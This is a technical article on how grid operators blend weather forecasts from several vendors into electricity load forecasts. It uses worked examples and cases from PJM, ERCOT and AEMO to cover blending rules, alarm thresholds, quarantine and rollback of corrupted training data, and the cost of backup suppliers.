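Grid operators combine forecasts in different ways. PJM takes a weighted average of forecasts from three weather vendors and adjusts the weights for performance (PJM, 2023). In Texas, ERCOT combines load forecasts instead of weather forecasts. It runs the same load model with four choices of weather, gets two more forecasts from separate software, and takes the unweighted average of all six (Woodfin and Billo, 2024, *Board Education*).

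If three vendors are weighted equally, a third of any one vendor's error reaches the blend, however large the error. If one vendor is wrong, the median still always stays between the other two forecasts, which limits the damage. Weighting by recent accuracy can help or hurt, depending on which vendor is wrong. One common formula makes each weight proportional to 1 / (recent typical error)². In the table, the vendor that forecasts 38°C has had recent errors of either 1°C or 4°C, and the other two have had errors of 2°C.

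| Rule | Blended forecast | Load error if 31°C is right | Load error if 38°C is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 33.0°C | +600 MW | −1,500 MW |
| Median | 31.0°C | 0 | −2,100 MW |
| Recent accuracy, outlier's error 1°C | 35.5°C | +1,350 MW | −750 MW |
| Recent accuracy, outlier's error 4°C | 31.3°C | +100 MW | −2,000 MW |

The last column shows the cost of ignoring an outlier that turns out to be right. Suppose the true temperature will be either 31 or 38°C, and each megawatt of under-forecast costs k times as much as a megawatt of over-forecast. The average then has a lower expected cost than the median if the chance of 38°C is greater than:

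1 / (1 + k)

If shortages cost four times as much as surpluses, the average is the better choice when the outlier has more than a 20% chance of being right.

Unlike a formula, a forecaster can estimate that chance by checking satellite images or phoning the vendor. At PJM, operators use experience and judgement to adjust current and next-day load forecasts (PJM, 2020). But forecasters may disagree about the same outlier, and they may have little time to assess it.

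The median has other limits. With only two feeds it is the same as the average, and Akman reports that in June 2025 only two of AEMO's four weather providers fed its demand forecasting system. The median can also fail when vendors share a source, because the utility then has fewer independent suppliers than contracts. Suppose the true temperature is 30°C, and three vendors forecast 30, 37 and 38°C because the last two share a faulty source. Using the median makes the demand forecast 2,100 MW too high, while using the average makes it 1,500 MW too high. Averaging the two related feeds first, then averaging the result with the third feed, reduces the error to 1,125 MW.

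One of ERCOT's six load forecasts uses the most extreme day-ahead weather forecast for each zone to guard against under-forecasting. This means it will also use a false forecast if that forecast is the most extreme. In the 300 MW example, a vendor that wrongly forecast a temperature 7 degrees higher than any other vendor's would raise that load forecast by 2,100 MW and the average of the six by 350 MW. A falsely mild forecast would not affect that load forecast.

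### When recent accuracy misleads

Weighting vendors by their past accuracy works well in ordinary conditions. In POWER's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Develop Electricity Load Forecasts*, a Drillinginfo executive describes how his company used such weights to blend data from four weather vendors. In June 2017, no single vendor was the most accurate in all four test cities, and the blend improved accuracy by 4% to 23%. The test covered only one month, and the company sells the blend.

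A vendor can earn a high weight on easy days and then fail on the day that matters. Suppose a vendor's typical error is 1°C on mild days, while two competitors' errors are 1.5°C. After a mild month, the formula above gives this vendor a weight of 53%. On the first very hot day, its forecast is 5 degrees too low and the others are 2 degrees too low:

| Weights | Error on the hot day |
|---|---|
| Accuracy over the past mild month | −1,080 MW |
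| Equal | −900 MW |
| Accuracy on earlier hot days | −670 MW |

Scoring hot days separately gives the best result here, but a five-month summer has only about 15 days in its hottest tenth. The weights for those days should therefore be based on several years of archived forecasts, provided the vendor has not changed its method.

Short scoring periods also let chance affect which vendor scores better. Suppose one vendor's daily error is 0.3°C smaller than another's on average, and the difference has a day-to-day standard deviation of 1°C. If the days are independent, the better vendor will still look worse in about one week out of five. An intruder could also exploit the rule by leaving a feed accurate until it gains a high weight, then corrupting it. A cap on each vendor's weight limits all these problems. With a cap of 40%, a 7-degree error at one vendor can move the blend by at most 2.8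 degrees.

### AEMO's provider scores

AEMO's *Temperature Forecast Analysis for Summer 2023-24* (2024) gives more detail than a single ranking of its forecast providers. It compares Providers A, B and C at eight weather stations from November 2023 to March 2024, for forecasts made 1, 4, 24 and 72 hours ahead, and scores the hottest 10% of temperatures separately.

| Forecast made | Best provider, all temperatures | Best provider, hottest 10% |
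|---|---|---|
| 1 hour ahead | B | B |
| 4 hours ahead | B | B |
| 24 hours ahead | B | C |
| 72 hours ahead | B | B |

The exception matters because utilities schedule many power plants a day ahead and have the least spare capacity on the hottest days. An operator that chose Provider B for its overall score would have had the second-best forecast for scheduling plants on those days. The results also varied by station. At Archerfield airport in Brisbane, Provider B's day-ahead forecasts were less accurate overall than in the previous summer, but more accurate on the hottest days.

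AEMO distinguishes a provider's average bias from the spread of its errors. Forecasts that are always 1 degree too cool are easy to correct, but forecasts that are 3 degrees too warm on some days and 3 degrees too cool on others are not.

Provider B replaced an underperforming provider in February 2022. AEMO found that Provider B's one-hour forecasts were the worst of the three in its first winter, but they were the best by summer 2023-24.

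Provider A has a longer record of weak results. AEMO's *Temperature Forecast Analysis for Summer 2020-21* found that the other two providers' midday forecasts were typically more accurate 24 hours ahead than Provider A's were 4 hours ahead. (Provider B was then a different company.) Provider A was still the least accurate overall in 2023-24. Giving such a provider equal weight makes a blended forecast less accurate, but dropping it may also be a mistake, because a weaker forecast can still improve a well-weighted blend of two. This happens if the correlation between their errors is lower than the ratio of the smaller typical error to the larger. For typical errors of 1.5 and 2°C, that limit is 0.75.

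### When every supplier is wrong

The median of several forecasts, or their average with positive weights, always lies between the lowest and highest forecasts. If three vendors forecast 30, 31 and 32°C and the temperature reaches 34°C, neither method can give more than 32°C, and the load forecast will be at least 600 MW too low.

All of AEMO's providers erred in the other direction on 22 January 2024. A cool change and storms reached Brisbane earlier than expected, and between 4 and 6 p.m. every provider's forecast for Archerfield was too warm, by up to 3°C. Even the forecasts made an hour ahead were too warm.

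Queensland's demand ran above the day-ahead forecast throughout the day and reached a record 11,005 MW at 5 p.m., even though a summer temperature forecast that is too warm normally makes the load forecast too high. The air was more humid than expected, so air conditioners worked harder, and cloud reduced rooftop solar output. AEMO had also lowered its day-ahead forecast for the evening peak by up to 500 MW after comparing it with past demand records, the weather and load growth. That adjustment probably made the forecast worse, because demand broke the previous record by 935 MW and past records were therefore a poor guide.

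An operator can prepare for such days by running several weather scenarios through the load model. Itron, which sells load forecasting software, suggests that operators can be more confident when the load forecasts are close together. Akman describes a tool at AEMO that runs 12 versions of a detailed weather forecast through the load model. For New South Wales on 14 March 2024, the demand forecasts differed by about 1,500 MW. Actual demand was about 600 MW below the main forecast because a cool change came early. The 12 versions come from one weather forecasting system, so they can share an error, and close agreement between them is weak evidence that the feed is sound.

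### ERCOT's backup in December 2022

A backup can be worth using even if it is worse than the main system. ERCOT upgraded its main load forecasting software on 6 December 2022, shortly before a severe winter storm. According to ERCOT (2023), the new version made the models subtract the usual holiday drop in demand twice. The forecasts for 23 and 24 December were obviously too low, so ERCOT switched to its backup models.

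S&P Global reported that the backup's forecasts were also too low, partly because of its single weather provider. ERCOT says switching was still the right decision because the backup did better than the main models, which had the holiday fault. Nobody has suggested tampering. Itron, which makes the main software, denied that the software was at fault and said ERCOT had not had time to test the upgrade thoroughly.

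On 21 December, ERCOT forecast a peak of 67,775 MW for the next day, but demand reached 73,658 MW, which was 5,883 MW higher. Only part of this error can have come from the software and the backup's single weather source. The cold front reached the major cities several hours early, and Woodfin (2023), in *Review of Winter Storm Elliott*, notes that the cold was deeper and arrived more quickly than the national weather models had forecast. Several other US grid operators also under-forecast demand, by up to 9%. Adding vendors would probably have helped ERCOT less than the number of contracts would suggest, because most vendors base their forecasts on those same national models.

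The grid stayed reliable because ERCOT had prepared for more demand than its models predicted. It also chose the most conservative wind and solar forecasts. Its operating reserves never fell below 4,052 MW, well above the 2,300 MW at which it declares an emergency.

Afterwards, ERCOT decided to buy a new external load forecast and more raw weather forecasts, develop models for extreme cold, and test software upgrades on holidays and other unusual days. Woodfin and Billo report that by June 2024 ERCOT was using four public weather models and three vendors' forecasts, and had contracts that would bring the total to 14. However, three of the four public models came from NOAA, so the sources were less independent than their number suggests.

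The load forecasting software is another point of concentration. An Itron director told S&P Global that the company's software forecasts about 65% of the peak load at North America's nine grid operators. A fault in a new version could affect several operators if they upgraded at the same time.

### Alarms and fallbacks

A utility should set its alarm thresholds before it needs them. The following would suit the example utility, which gives three vendors equal weights:

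| Signal | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One feed differs from the median of the others | 2°C for three hours | Forecaster checks the feed |
| One feed differs from the median of the others | 4°C for three hours | Software removes the feed |
| Feed stops updating | Two missed updates | Software removes the feed |
| All paid feeds differ from a public forecast | 2.5°C for three hours | Forecaster looks for a shared fault and considers extra reserve |
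| Demand differs from the forecast although the feeds agree | 400 MW, likely to persist | Forecaster revises the load forecast |

An error just under 4 degrees at one vendor would move the blend by 1.3 degrees and the load forecast by 400 MW. A utility with less spare capacity should choose a lower limit.

If the difference between feeds normally has a spread of 1°C, about 5% of hours will exceed 2°C by chance. When a front is approaching, the spread could double, and about 5% of hours would then exceed 4°C. The limits should therefore come from the utility's own archive and vary with the weather. ERCOT's *Forecast Variability Report* (2026) shows one way to rate each day in advance. For the peak on 30 August 2026, it rated the potential load error low (below 1,500 MW) and the potential wind and solar errors medium. It rated the potential net load error high (above 4,000 MW) because the separate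 errors could add up.

An outlier removed from the blend may still be right. In the first example, the software would remove the 38°C forecast, leaving an average of 30.5°C. If 38°C were right, the load forecast would be 2,250 MW too low. The forecaster should keep the rejected forecast on the screen and consider putting fast-starting plants on standby until newer data confirms it or rules it out.

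The software also needs a replacement ready. This is usually the remaining vendors, then a public forecast, then the last good forecast from the suspect vendor. If all three fail, the forecaster can use demand from similar past days. WattClarity reported that an automatic switch of this kind ended the Australian incident of 19 August 2025.

A utility should run its load forecast on the fallback feed for a day each month, alongside the normal forecast. This would show whether the backup accepts only one weather provider, so the utility doesn't first discover the problem during a storm. It would also show whether the load model needs a separate correction for the fallback feed.

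### Quarantine, rollback and retraining

Removing the feed corrects the live weather input, but the load model may already have learned from false data. Suppose a software fault at one of the three vendors makes its hot-afternoon forecasts 1.5 degrees too low from 10 June. This is below the 2-degree alarm and lowers the blend by 0.5 degrees. On 1 July, analysts retrain a load model that relies heavily on recent weeks. It learns to add 150 MW on hot afternoons, which compensates for the low feed. On 14 July the vendor's error grows to 6 degrees:

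| Time | Action | Error in the 5 p.m. load forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 14 July, 5:10 a.m. | New forecasts arrive and the alarm goes off | −450 MW |
| 5:11 a.m. | Software removes the vendor from the blend | +150 MW |
| 5:25 a.m. | Forecaster confirms that the other two vendors agree with a public forecast | +150 MW |
| 9 a.m. | Analyst traces the fault to about 10 June and quarantines 8 June to 14 July | +150 MW |
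| 11 a.m. | Analyst finds every model trained on those dates | +150 MW |
| Noon | Utility restores the load model from 1 June | About 0 |
| 17 July | Analysts retrain the model on repaired data and start running it beside the restored one | |
| 31 July | Retrained model goes live if it has performed at least as well | |

When the forecast swings from too low to too high at 5:11, an engineer might blame the two good vendors and put the bad one back.

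The quarantine begins two days before the fault appears to start because the analyst cannot date the fault exactly. The utility should keep the quarantined data in the archive, marked as unfit for training, because the vendor or an investigator may need it. If tampering seems possible, the utility should phone the vendor on a number it already has, since an intruder may be reading the vendor's email.

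Leaving out the 37 quarantined days could remove most of the summer's hot weather from the training data. It is usually better to replace the bad forecasts with another vendor's for the same days, after correcting for the usual difference between the two vendors. AEMO did something similar after Australia's weather bureau moved its Hobart airport station in August 2022. Until AEMO switched to the new site in October, it used the latest available forecasts in place of the old station's readings, both to train its demand models and to score its weather providers. Substituting forecasts for readings keeps the training history complete, but it hides the forecasts' errors and could favour the provider whose forecasts fill the gap. The archive should mark the substituted values so that analysts can leave them out of the scores.

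If the utility has recorded which frozen snapshot each model used, analysts can find the affected models with a simple search. The search should include wind, solar and line-rating models, along with any model that uses the load forecast as an input. Analysts should also recalculate the blending weights and bias corrections, because software fits these to past data too.

Restoring an earlier version can be quick. AEMO's *NEM Dispatch Engine Constraint Calculation Error 10 August 2022* describes a faulty change to the software that schedules Australian power plants. The change created false requirements for reserves in every region and drove reserve prices to or near the market limit. AEMO reversed it, and the problem ended at 12:40 that day. Reversing the change was enough because the error was in the software. A utility with a bad weather feed also has to remove the feed, or the restored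 model will receive false temperatures too.

The restored model will be several weeks out of date, so analysts should use it only until they have trained and tested a new one. They can compare the two by running both on the same past days with the actual weather, as ERCOT does each month to measure its models' own errors. They should then repeat the comparison with archived forecasts from the sound vendors. Ordinary retraining can cause a difference of 50 MW, so a smaller difference between the models may be chance.

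Restoring the vendor's feed should be the last step, after the vendor has explained the fault and its forecasts have matched the other suppliers' for perhaps two weeks, including some hot days.

### What a second supplier costs

A weather subscription may cost a small utility nearly as much as a large one, but the large one gains far more from it. Suppose a second vendor charges $60,000 a year, both vendors have typical errors of 2°C, and the errors have a correlation of 0.8. Averaging the two feeds reduces the typical error by about 5%. If each megawatt of load forecast error costs $10 an hour for 4,000 hours a year, the annual saving is:

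| Utility | Load per degree | Saving from better accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 300 MW | About $1.2 million |
| Small | 6 MW | About $25,000 |

The large utility recovers the fee many times over. The small one has to recover the other $35,000 by avoiding bad days. A 6-degree error for five hours would put its load forecast off by 36 MW and cost $18,000 if replacement power cost an extra $100 per MWh. The second vendor would have to prevent about two such days a year, and an otherwise reliable feed seems unlikely to have that many.

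Free public forecasts are a better choice for most small utilities. With one paid vendor and forecasts from NOAA and ECMWF, a utility has three forecasts and can take their median. It still has to write and maintain the software that downloads the public forecasts. It also has to correct them for each station, as ISO New England's prototype shows, because the nearest grid point may be miles away.

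Public forecasts protect well against faults at the vendor, such as a wrong station, a frozen feed or an intruder. They protect less well against an error at a weather centre, since the vendor probably relies on the same centre. If the vendor mainly uses ECMWF, the utility should give its own NOAA download more weight as a check.

Small utilities can also share the cost of testing vendors. EPRI ran its solar forecast trial on the Solar Forecast Arbiter, an open-source platform that scores competing vendors anonymously and can handle wind and load forecasts as well. Several neighbouring utilities could run one trial together, then pay for a shared backup feed. If that feed failed, they would all lose their backup at once, so each should also keep its own public download.
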